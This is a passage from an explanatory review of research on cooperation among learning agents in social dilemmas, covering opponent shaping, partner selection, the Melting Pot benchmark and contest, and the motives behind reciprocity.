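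Advantage Alignment scales better than LOLA. The paper that introduced it tested it on a negotiation game and on Commons Harvest, and reported the best results so far on the continuous-action version of the negotiation game. But *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of its success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation, caused by the usual way of estimating advantages. In that paper's simulated investment game, Advantage Alignment agents shared the cost of reducing climate risk and spent money on it only at critical moments, while ordinary PPO agents spent too much and did not coordinate. It's hard to say how much of this result comes from opponent shaping and how much from the bias.

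### Learning to shape over many episodes

Another way to avoid LOLA's assumptions is to let the agent find out by trial and error how its partner learns, without a formula for the partner's learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), or M-FOS, treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each step is an episode of the original game. The agent chooses a policy for each episode, and its reward is what that policy earns. Because the partner learns between episodes, an agent that maximises its reward over many episodes has a reason to influence what the partner learns.

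According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a flaw in how such methods assign credit. Learning agents usually play many games in parallel and update their policies on the average result. Suppose an agent and its partner play 100 games at a time, and the agent gains 1 point by defecting in one of them. The defection has only a hundredth of the influence on the partner's next policy, but that policy applies to all of the next 100 games. A method that follows each game separately counts the whole gain but only a hundredth of the damage, so defecting looks profitable.

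Their method, COALA-PG, corrects this. With B games played in parallel, the credit for an action is

(1/B) × [ the agent's reward in the rest of this game + its reward from all B games in later episodes ]

The correction requires no second derivatives and no access to the partner's policy or learning rule. The agent's network retains information from several episodes, so the agent can observe its partner learning and adjust its own behavior.

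Meulemans and colleagues tested this on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neural-network agents. They trained COALA-PG agents against both naive learners and other COALA-PG agents, without telling them which kind they were facing. The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule, or with a version that ignored the parallel games, ended up defecting.

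COALA-PG agents also played CleanUp-Lite, the small two-player cleaning game in which reciprocal Q-augmentation gave unclear results. They exploited naive partners by getting them to fire at them less often and do more of the cleaning, but the naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they earned more than agents trained by the other methods, divided the cleaning more fairly and fired less. Each result comes from five runs, and the naive agents did not learn the game from scratch because that would have taken too long.

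### Why two extorters end up cooperating

It seems strange that agents that extort weaker learners cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues studied this in a Prisoner's Dilemma simple enough to calculate exactly. They used the payoffs from Foerster and colleagues, with 2 added to each.

A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when it started out always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

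In the earlier example, an extorter with ρ = 0.6 lets its partner gain a little, 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.15 points, from each additional act of cooperation. If both agents are extorters, each gives the other an incentive to cooperate more. Unlike a naive learner, neither yields quickly, so neither can keep an unfair share.

Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reliably reached cooperation, and permanent mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium in them. Groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. In these groups, no agent learns quickly enough for the others to see how their behaviour affects it, so an agent has no evidence that reciprocating would increase its reward. In a mixed group, agents have a reason to stop defecting, because naive learners respond to reciprocity, and a reason to stop extorting, because other learning-aware agents resist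 it.

Meulemans and colleagues used this to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks ahead only a few learning steps, the modeled learner still resembles the real partner, which is another LOLA agent, so the agent is in effect training against naive and learning-aware partners at once. If it looks ahead many steps, the modeled learner drifts away from the real partner and only the incentive to extort remains. In their simulations, two such agents tried to extort each other and earned little, and an agent that looked 20 steps ahead extorted a new naive learner. Results improved when the update included more of the ordinary gradient, which responds to the partner's actual current policy.

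LOLA's cooperation therefore depends on the learning rule, but only because a short look-ahead happens to imitate a mixed group.

### Working out a partner's strategy during play

In these experiments, naive agents learn quickly and learning-aware agents observe them over many episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) showed that one kind of agent can do both. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of a game before choosing each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, an ability called in-context learning.

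The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, facing another learning agent in half of their games and a randomly generated fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round in the other half. They had to work out from their partner's moves what they were facing.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, and both led to cooperation across ten runs. One was a standard actor-critic method, which normally leads to mutual defection. The other, a new method, trains a network to predict the game and uses its predictions to choose better actions.

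Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents defected when they trained only with another learning agent, and also when they faced the same mixture of partners but were told at the start who their partner was. Agents told who their partner was probably defected because they could learn one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against learners, and their play against learners collapsed into defection, as it does for naive learners. An agent without this information has to use the same flexible behaviour with both.

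Three further experiments tested whether cooperation arises through extortion here too:

- An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and find a good response within a single game.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it, by taking advantage of its readiness to adapt.
- When two of these extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and over the course of training.

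The varied training population produces the cooperation here, since the actor-critic method defects without it. However, the evidence comes from small networks playing one game. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to large language models, which also adapt in context and learn from varied data, but they didn't test this.

Experiments with language models show that variety in their original training data is not enough to produce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made the models greedy in every social dilemma tested, and the researchers turned to Advantage Alignment instead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studied whether one language model could shape another towards outcomes that benefit both instead of exploiting it. In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers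 changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best result, and shaping could then lead to a good outcome for both players. This is evidence that shaping can spread cooperation, but the changed payoffs had already made cooperation serve the shaper's self-interest.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that shaping tended to produce more prosocial outcomes than naive learning in grid worlds with long episodes. It also warns that people could use shaping to do harm.

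### Training with hidden motives

Training can also vary how much agents value each other's rewards. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) trains agents with random weights that determine how much of each other's reward they share, and gives them only partial information about these weights. It then tests whether the agents reciprocate and form teams when each receives only its own reward.

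This might work because an agent that gives enough weight to its partner's reward, like the prosocial agents described earlier, gains by cooperating whatever its partner does. In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, that weight has to be above one third. An agent with a lower weight gains by defecting, unless its partner will reciprocate. A partner's moves are therefore evidence of its motives, and an agent that observes them can learn whom it is worth cooperating with. If agents keep doing this when reward sharing stops, they will reciprocate even with selfish rewards.

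The agents share rewards during training and are selfish only when tested. Any reciprocity they show comes from the variety and uncertainty of that training. Weis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, receive only their own reward throughout.

### Choosing whom to play with

In the studies described so far, agents could not choose their partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) lets each agent choose a partner at the start of every round, after seeing what everyone did in their last game. The pair then plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. The agents are ordinary Q-learners with no added rewards. A separate network chooses partners and learns only from the games that follow.

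An agent can't refuse a partner that chooses it, so defectors can always find someone to play with, but they lose games when other agents stop choosing them. If everybody cooperates, an agent plays two games a round on average, one with a partner it chose and one with a partner that chose it, and earns 6 points. A defector that nobody chooses plays only the game it arranges, which earns it 4 points if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner retaliates. If the defector still played two games with cooperators, as it might under random matching, it would earn 8.

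The payoffs also help. None is negative, so an agent never loses by being chosen, even by a defector. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff would not change the incentives in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would here, because the number of games varies. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, an agent would lose or at best break even each time it was chosen.

In 14 runs, randomly matched agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners went through four phases:

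1. They chose partners badly, so cooperating brought no benefit, and almost all of them learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they learned to pick cooperators and mostly exploited them. Cooperators got more invitations, which kept them in the running.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to retaliate, and exploitation fell.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

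Tit-for-tat players get fewer invitations after they retaliate, though, because others see only an agent's last move, and a player that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself. During the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited from the tit-for-tat players' punishment without losing invitations by punishing defectors themselves. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation would not be stable without the punishers.

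A similar sequence appeared in several of the experimental settings in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026). Cooperation rose, exploiters took advantage of it, mutual defection spread, and cooperation then recovered, whether or not agents knew who their opponent was.

### How much agents need to know about each other

Anastassacos and colleagues let every agent see everyone's last move. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues asked how much of this information agents need, using the same payoffs and again giving agents no right to refuse.

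When agents knew only how others had last treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when both the agents choosing partners and the agents they chose learned from each game whom to pick in future. Agents with only this information tended to return to partners they already knew, which left them vulnerable when a partner changed its behaviour.

Leung and colleagues then added to each game one randomly chosen observer who remembered both players' moves. In populations of 30 agents, averaged over 20 simulations, mutual cooperation rose above 90% and stayed there. Each agent chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when agents relied on their own experience. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

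Most of the successful agents played tit-for-tat. When Leung and colleagues made the agents explore more, cooperation stayed below 80%, because more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population was less able to resist defectors. Partner choice therefore works together with retaliation in these experiments, and both require information about what others have done.

### The effect of leaving, without retaliation

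*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies partner selection among agents that cannot retaliate because they have no memory. Each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. A fixed rule decides whether a pair stays together for the next round. The paper compares four rules: always stay, always switch, stay only if both cooperated, and stay only if both defected.

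In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player b and mutual defection gives each c, which is smaller. An exploiter gets b + c and its victim gets 0, so defecting always gains c in the current round. They proved that if pairs always stay together or always separate, average learning leads the whole population to defect. Under the two rules that depend on what the players did, cooperation increases in a two-round game if

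b × (variance of the agents' cooperation rates) > 2c

The variance matters because a good partner is only worth keeping if the next one might be worse. Suppose that half of the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, so a new partner cooperates 50% of the time on average. If pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation, an agent that has just cooperated can expect its next partner to cooperate 66% of the time, because it usually keeps good partners and replaces bad ones. The gain of 16 percentage points equals the variance of the cooperation rates, 0.16. If all agents cooperated half the time, the rule would bring no gain.

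Keeping pairs of defectors together works just as well over two rounds, because a defector risks staying paired with another defector, while a cooperator always gets a new partner.

The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8 times c. Russell and colleagues give 4 times, which doesn't match their formula. Longer games make the condition easier to meet.

Russell and colleagues checked the theory with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Of the four rules, only the two conditional ones produced groups of cooperators. The formula requires a variance above 0.067, but the starting population had a variance of only 0.05. Chance differences in what individual agents learned probably raised it above the threshold. When all the agents started at exactly 50%, a higher learning rate spread them out, and a group of cooperators formed.

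Leaving is therefore enough to produce cooperation even when the agents themselves don't reciprocate, because the matching rule responds to defection for them. But in both the theory and the simulations, one group of agents ends up almost always cooperating while another almost always defects.

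## How well does the cooperation hold up with new partners, larger groups and changed rewards?

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far either with their training partners or against one simple kind of selfish opponent. Outside that setting, an agent will meet unfamiliar partners, and perhaps larger groups or different payoffs. How well it copes depends partly on the information its method needs. For example, a method that relies on everyone's rewards won't work where rewards are private. The table compares the main methods by the information they need, the number of players per game in the tests, and whether the players can differ.

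| Method | What an agent must observe or know | Players per game | Can the players differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Co-player's actions and rewards; a simulator during play | 2 | Only if they agree how to divide the gains |
| CCC | Own reward during play; both players' rewards and a simulator beforehand | 2 | Only if they agree how to divide the gains |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | All actions; who can help whom | 4 | Yes, in whom they can help |
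| Niceness network | The innovator's states and actions | 2 and 5 | No |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | Co-player's actions; the whole state | 2 | In payoffs, in matrix games |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's rewards | 2 to 10 | Badly, unless rewards are rescaled |
| Social influence | Others' actions, and in one version their policies | 2 and 5 | In the trapped-agent test |
| DRIVE | Neighbours' reported rewards | 2 to 12 | Proofs assume that rewards change alike for all |
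| LOLA | Co-player's policy and rewards, or estimates of them | 2 | The formula allows it |
| Advantage Alignment | An estimate of each co-player's advantage | Up to 7 | The formula allows it |
| Partner choice | Others' recent moves | Pairs from groups of up to 50 | Tests used equal payoffs |

Most methods that respond to a particular player's behaviour have been tested only in pairs, and the methods tested more extensively in groups tend to need access to everyone's rewards. Imitators using the niceness network did reciprocate in groups of five, but all four responded to the same innovator, so none had to choose whom to respond to.

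### Why self-play scores say little about strangers

In self-play, an agent's partners come from the same training as the agent. If they never defect, it gets no practice in dealing with defection, as happened with the cooperators trained on summed rewards in Coins. If they always divide the work in the same way, it learns only its own share.

The guilty agents in Cleanup could fail in new groups, and their training score would not measure that risk. In groups of five, two agents learned to clean. Suppose the same two always clean, and we form a new group by drawing five times at random from the original five, allowing repeats. The new group has a 35% chance of having exactly two cleaners again and an 8% chance of having none, in which case no apples grow. If all five places go to copies of one randomly chosen agent, the chance of having no cleaner is 60%.

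### Melting Pot

DeepMind built a test suite, Melting Pot, around this problem. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the cars will have to deal with human drivers and rival makes.

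Melting Pot separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the players. Agents can practise on the substrate as much as their designers like. In the test they share it with a background population of agents they have never met, and they can't learn during the test. The agents being tested are the focal population. There are three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers.
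- In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in with their conventions.
- In universalisation mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which exposes agents that leave some job to others.

Most background agents are reinforcement learners trained on simple rewards that produce a desired behaviour. For more complex agents, the designers use a short script to chain several trained behaviours together. One such agent in Cleanup cleans only while other players are cleaning.

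The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone, on a scale set by two reference agents:

score = (focal reward − random agent's reward) / (exploiter's reward − random agent's reward)

The random agent ignores its observations. The exploiter is a selfish learner trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps, so it has already learned to play with the co-players that the focal agents meet for the first time.

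### How selfish and prosocial agents scored

Leibo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on 21 games, each in a selfish version that learned from the agent's own reward and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward. The selfish versions scored higher overall. In a Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored close to the random agent when they played with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

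In Cleanup, by contrast, only the prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random behaviour. Background players also earned more on average when the focal agents were prosocial, usually without their earnings becoming more unequal. The main score does not include this benefit.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and trained new agents. Selfish agents again did best overall, but this time prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt, Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Harvest. Both the scenarios and the algorithms had changed between studies, so it's hard to say what reversed the Stag Hunt result. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that doing well across the suite would require agents that can shift between self-interest and prosociality as the situation demands.

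Neither team tested inequity aversion, the first method to succeed in Cleanup. In principle, agents with both guilt and envy cooperate conditionally, which is close to what Agapiou and colleagues ask for. But the agents that solved Cleanup had only guilt, which made them easy to exploit, and they divided the labour in a way that Melting Pot penalises. I expect they would do worse there than their training results suggest.

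### What won the Melting Pot contest

In 2023 the organisers turned the Melting Pot suite into a public contest with four games: an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup, a contest over territory, and a berry-planting game for sixteen players. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) that it drew over 600 participants. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios and inspect the background agents in them, but the final ranking used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best published baseline.

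The winning entry followed a separate set of hand-written rules for each game rather than learning. In Cleanup, the agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest go to eat. A cleaner leaves the river when it has seen no waste for 20 steps, or when it has seen enough other players in the water, and goes back when it has seen no apples for three steps. In the territory game, the agents open with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a stranger and try to get it within range of their beam.

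Signals like these let focal agents cooperate with each other at the expense of background agents. Trivedi and colleagues describe two focal agents that eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. In a Cleanup scenario with a background agent that reciprocates cooperation, focal agents lined up to recognise each other and cleaned briefly, which was enough to get the background agent to join in. They then switched to eating apples.

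Teams with high scores often left the background agents with low ones, and the ranking did not discourage this because it counted only focal rewards. The problem was worst among hand-written entries. The top two teams also ranked highly because of a few games and did badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a contest should rank teams game by game and measure everyone's welfare. They also suspect that the unseen scenarios resembled the practice ones more than intended.

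*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined what distinguished the higher-scoring entries. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry, the researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how well it does in scenarios that demand a given skill and in scenarios with no such demand. The higher-scoring entries stood out mainly in how well they did without the demand. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to do better at reciprocity and following conventions.

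I find this persuasive as a criticism of the ranking, but less persuasive as a measurement of particular skills. Of the 16 labels, three duplicated others. For example, "teaching" and "sanctioning" appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate them. Tešić and colleagues also dropped every label that wasn't associated with lower scores, which left seven. Their estimates for forgiveness hardly differed between entries, which they suggest is because too few scenarios called for it.

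The successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), also emphasizes unfamiliar situations but uses agents built on language models.

### A co-player that keeps learning to exploit

In Melting Pot, neither the tested agents nor their partners learn during a test, so it can't show what happens when a partner keeps learning how to exploit the agents. The clearest evidence on that comes from experiments that put selfish learners against amTFT in Coins, against the switching version of RQA in matrix games, and against the imitators in Cleanup. In each case the selfish learners became more cooperative.

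These learners all improve in small steps from their own rewards, but people search differently. Contest entrants could submit two versions a day during the first phase. In the next phase, which lasted ten days, they received scores on 12 of the unseen scenarios and could revise their agents. Under those conditions, they found the trick of getting a reciprocator to start working and then leaving it to keep working.

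*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* adds a test with more players. Five copies of the trained agent played a Harvest-like game from Melting Pot alongside two exploiting agents and scored 1.63, well above all the baselines. The exploiters had finished learning before the test, so the result shows that the agents can resist greedy neighbours, but not whether they can resist an adversary that adapts.

### Punishment that hits the whole group

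An agent with one partner can punish defection by playing selfishly for a while, because the punishment falls on the defector. In five-player Cleanup, the same response means that nobody cleans, so the three players who did nothing wrong lose reward along with the defector. Conditional cooperation in a group therefore needs either a way to punish individual players, such as the fining beam, or a way to leave the group.

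Fines can set off feuds, as they seem to have done among the inequity-averse agents in the 2026 comparison's version of Harvest. Partner choice targets the right individuals, but it only works when people or agents play in pairs. In a shared orchard, for example, nobody can choose who else eats from the trees.

Badly aimed punishment can weaken other players' incentive to cooperate, as some of the contest's background agents show. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, players move around a map, collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, and play a round when they meet. Certain background agents cooperate until a player has defected on them once, twice or three times, then defect in every later encounter. A player who meets one later may be punished for something another player did. One of the leading teams decided that such agents encouraged defection, and built players that choose to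 cooperate or defect at the start and never change.

Retaliation is also more fragile in larger groups. Suppose every player cooperates as long as everyone did so in the last round, but each defects by accident 1% of the time. Two players can expect the first accident after about 50 rounds, five players after about 20, and twelve after about 9. A rule that forgives slowly would keep a large group in a state of punishment for much of the game.

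### Noise and mistaken retaliation

The evidence about noise is less complete. Random errors made tit-for-tat lose its lead in the replayed tournament. In risky Pong, CCC was open to exploitation, while amTFT held up.

The unforgiving agents in the contest would do much worse over a long game. If a cooperative partner defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, an agent that tolerates no defections will stop cooperating after about 100 rounds on average, and one that reacts only to the third defection will stop after about 300. Tolerating more defections only delays this, because these agents never return to cooperating.

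Noise can affect what an action achieves as well as which action an agent takes. Wei and colleagues, for example, added an unreliable cleaning beam to Cleanup. They had argued that agents judging by past rewards would struggle when outcomes are uncertain, and inequity-averse agents did share the cleaning less often than agents with the combined preference. But the same was true with a reliable beam, so the result is weak evidence that noise caused the difference. No other player mistook the beam's failures for defection here either, since neither preference keeps a record of offences.

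### Unequal roles

Melting Pot 2.0 lets players in the same game have different observations, actions or tastes. In the contest's berry-planting game, for example, eight of the sixteen players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The map has 348 plants in three colours, and berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour.

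From the published rules we can work out what is at stake. With the colours evenly mixed, a berry ripens with probability 0.00058 per step. If every plant has the same colour, the probability is 0.00174, three times as high. Over a 2,000-step episode, if players ate every berry as it ripened and shared them equally, each would earn roughly:

| Planting | A player who prefers red |
|---|---|
| Even mix of colours | 34 |
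| All green | 76 |
| All red | 151 |

An agent that prefers red should help plant green if green is already winning, even though red would be worth twice as much to it. Planting earns no reward, but some agents still have to do it. One scenario tests whether four agents that prefer red will switch to planting green when they join twelve that all plant green.

An agent that compares rewards would treat the outcome as unfair no matter how hard everyone worked for it. Demir and colleagues tried to fix this problem by rescaling. The contest organisers analysed eight entries and estimated that all of them had low ability at this game, as they did at the Prisoner's Dilemma. The winning team avoided the social question by submitting two versions of its rules, one that always favours red and one that always favours green.

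### Changed payoffs and hidden rules

DRIVE handled drifting rewards better than fixed tokens did in Altmann and colleagues' experiments, but the agents could keep learning as the rewards changed. Changed rewards are harder to handle for an agent that has stopped learning. Melting Pot does not test this, because it lets agents train on every substrate in advance.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) directly tested cooperation under changing rules in *OpenSocialJax*, though with language models that receive a text description of the game instead of agents trained in it by reinforcement learning. They built versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose hidden rules change between episodes. In their Cleanup, players must discover which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste, and there are over 57 million possible sets of rules. In their Harvest, each colour of apple has its own schedule of reward and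 regrowth, so picking apples at the ripeness that gives the highest reward may lead to the worst regrowth. Each episode consists of five trials on the same map, and agents keep notes from one trial to the next.

Eight models each played in teams of five copies of themselves. Almost all improved between the first trial and the second, but several then got worse. In Cleanup, teams often earned more as they learned the rules, while fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In Harvest, every team eventually ate the last apple. Only two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did clearly better than a script that eats whatever it can reach.

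Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group. One cooperative agent kept the river clean for everybody and earned less itself as a result. In Harvest it could not save the trees, because its restraint still left the four others free to eat. Hughes and colleagues' single envious agent, however, protected its orchard by fining the others.

The results come from only three hidden configurations per model, and the agents had no training in reciprocity or fairness, so the results provide little evidence about how amTFT or inequity aversion would cope. They do show that working out the rules of a dilemma and cooperating in it are separate abilities, since the strongest model described the dilemma in its notes and still used up the apples.

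### Who is connected to whom

In most experiments, any agent can meet any other. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, from August 2026, places 32 Q-learning agents on a network and lets each play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only with its neighbours. Each agent sees its current opponent's last move. The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran 100,000 rounds on each network.

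Denser networks produced more defection. In the simplest type, which links each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability passed 20%. Defection was also more common in networks with a shorter average path length, which is the average number of steps between two agents. Nearly all the networks of the simplest type with an average below 2.5 ended with more than 80% mutual defection. In the type built around a few well-connected hubs, networks with an average above 3 never went beyond 60%.

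The researchers explain the effect of density by comparing it with impatience. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player makes sense only if the next round is worth more than 0.2 of the present one. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, which lowers the value of its partner's future cooperation much as a smaller discount factor would. Taken literally, the comparison gives an agent with n neighbours an effective discount factor of about 0.99/n, which falls below 0.2 at five neighbours. A linking probability of 20% among 32 agents gives each about six. The calculation is rough, since an agent here reacts to its opponent's last move against anyone. The match is closer than this would lead one to expect, but it suggests that the explanation is broadly right.

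Density can't be the only factor. In the third type of network, the researchers kept the average number of neighbours at four and rewired some of the links at random. More rewiring shortened the paths between agents and brought more defection. The researchers argue that defection reaches everyone sooner when paths are short. Rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents who are all each other's neighbours, and those clusters could protect cooperators. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of shorter paths.

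A further experiment let agents choose partners from the whole population and varied what they knew about them. When agents saw a partner's last move and its identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. When they saw the last five or ten moves and the identity, it was above 50%, no longer clearly different from the level among agents who weren't told the identity. The drop occurred because a defector has to learn only how to treat its one chosen victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. Weis and colleagues similarly found that telling paired agents what kind of partner they faced led them to defect.

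### Human partners

Leibo and colleagues say a good agent should be able to deal with unfamiliar humans, among other partners, but neither Melting Pot nor the contest included human players. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the rewards of background agents could give some indication of how trained agents would affect people. By that measure, the contest's top entries look worrying and the prosocial agents of 2021 look good.

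Tests with background agents only indicate how well an agent would cooperate with people, because background agents don't resent being used, warn each other or change how they play halfway through a test. People may also judge differently from the agents built to cooperate with them. Participants in Cushman's dice experiment punished others for bad luck, and a person might likewise punish an amTFT agent for bad luck that the agent would have excused.

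### How far to trust the numbers

Many of these comparisons, including those in the Melting Pot studies and OpenSocialJax, rest on very few training runs. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per game, and Guo and colleagues used three seeds per model. The contest's confidence intervals are narrow because each entry played 80 episodes of every scenario. They show how precisely the organisers measured a finished agent, not how often the same training method would produce an equally good one.

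The 1.63 that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports is the score of the best of ten agents, which the researchers chose and then evaluated 100 times. This follows the contest's protocol and is reasonable if the aim is to field one good agent. But if the scores of ten runs follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the figure overstates what a typical run achieves.

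Melting Pot's normalised scores, which put the random agent at 0 and the exploiter at 1, can be misleading. In its version of Coins, the random agent loses so many points that any other agent looks good by comparison. If, to use invented numbers, the random agent scored −100 and the exploiter 10, a pair of defectors that earned 0 would get a normalised score of 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one Cleanup scenario, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In the open version of Harvest, Leibo and colleagues found that exploiters do badly because they are too selfish for a game that requires cooperation, so a score above 1 there means only that an agent beat a weak baseline.

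Engineering details can also affect results more than the ideas being compared. The actor-critic baseline ranked last of the three algorithms in the 2021 study but first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is PopArt, a component they had added in the meantime that rescales rewards. They warn readers not to judge any algorithm by these results, since they had not tuned each one carefully. They also renamed the baseline, which several earlier papers, including McKee and colleagues', had called A3C or A2C, because it had become very different from the original A3C.

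The games also differ between papers. Hughes and colleagues' Harvest has five players and a regrowth radius of two squares. Wei and colleagues say they use the same default settings, but they describe a radius of three and train two players. Lupu and Precup's version has ten players and removes punished players instead of fining them. Melting Pot's Cleanup has seven players, while the original has five. Collective returns can't be compared across these versions, and neither can claims that a method "solves" Harvest.

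*SocialJax* (2025) partly addresses this problem by providing fast shared implementations and common baselines, including agents that learn from their own reward, agents that learn from a common reward, and SVO agents. Comparisons within one code base, with the same tuning effort for every method and fresh seeds for the final runs, are much stronger evidence than scores copied from earlier papers. The 2026 comparison of inequity aversion with prosocial and SVO agents met that standard, and it did not reproduce the success of envy in Harvest.

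## Do these agents care about others, or only trade?

Even when agents keep cooperating with new partners, their cooperation can depend on what they get back. A shopkeeper may give honest change out of decency or because she wants her customers to return, and we can tell which only when honesty no longer benefits her. Biologists, economists and philosophers have distinguished several motives people have for returning favours, and these distinctions also help to classify learning agents.

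### Four reasons to return a favour

Suppose a neighbour helped you carry a piano upstairs last year and now wants help with a wardrobe. You might agree for any of these reasons:

- Strategic reciprocity: you expect to need her again. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping non-relatives if they meet often and can refuse to help cheats. Axelrod's tournaments turned on the same logic. It requires no affection, and Eccles and colleagues mention that it may underlie the social lives of some fish.
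- Intrinsic reciprocity: she was kind to you, and you want to repay her even though she is moving abroad next week. You might also go out of your way to hurt someone who meant you harm. The economist Matthew Rabin built this motive into game theory in 1993, and Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later proposed a model in which outcomes and intentions both count. Ernst Fehr and Herbert Gintis use the term "strong reciprocity" for a readiness to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense, with no prospect of recovering the cost.
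- Concern for how outcomes are shared: she has a bad back and nobody else to ask. You would help even if she had never done anything for you. The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes a concern of this kind for money.
- A social norm: people on your street help each other with furniture and expect you to do the same. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, as *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports, holds that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow or approve of it. If the whole street gave up helping, you would feel free to stop.

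Intentions are the hardest of these to put into an agent. In Rabin's model, whether an act is kind or unkind depends on what else the person could have done. Giving you £2 is generous if the only alternative was nothing, but mean if they could have given you £10. The niceness network makes a similar comparison, but with what the partner usually does.

### Five tests

Each motive predicts different behaviour in some situation:

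1. Let the agent give something to a player that cannot give anything back. A strategic agent keeps everything, and an intrinsic reciprocator gives only to a player that has been kind. An agent that cares about distribution gives to anyone who has less.
2. Announce which round is the last. A strategic agent defects in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. It then has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. An intrinsic reciprocator still cooperates with a partner that has treated it well.
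3. Let it help a player that has never been able to help or harm anyone. An intrinsic reciprocator has no kindness to answer, so helping points to a concern for outcomes or to a norm.
4. Let it pay to punish a player for harming someone else. Strong reciprocators and norm-followers may do so. A strategic agent does so only if it gains, for instance through its reputation.
5. Pair it with a partner that cooperates whatever happens. A strategic agent eventually discovers that exploiting this partner costs nothing.

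### The golden rule is not reciprocity

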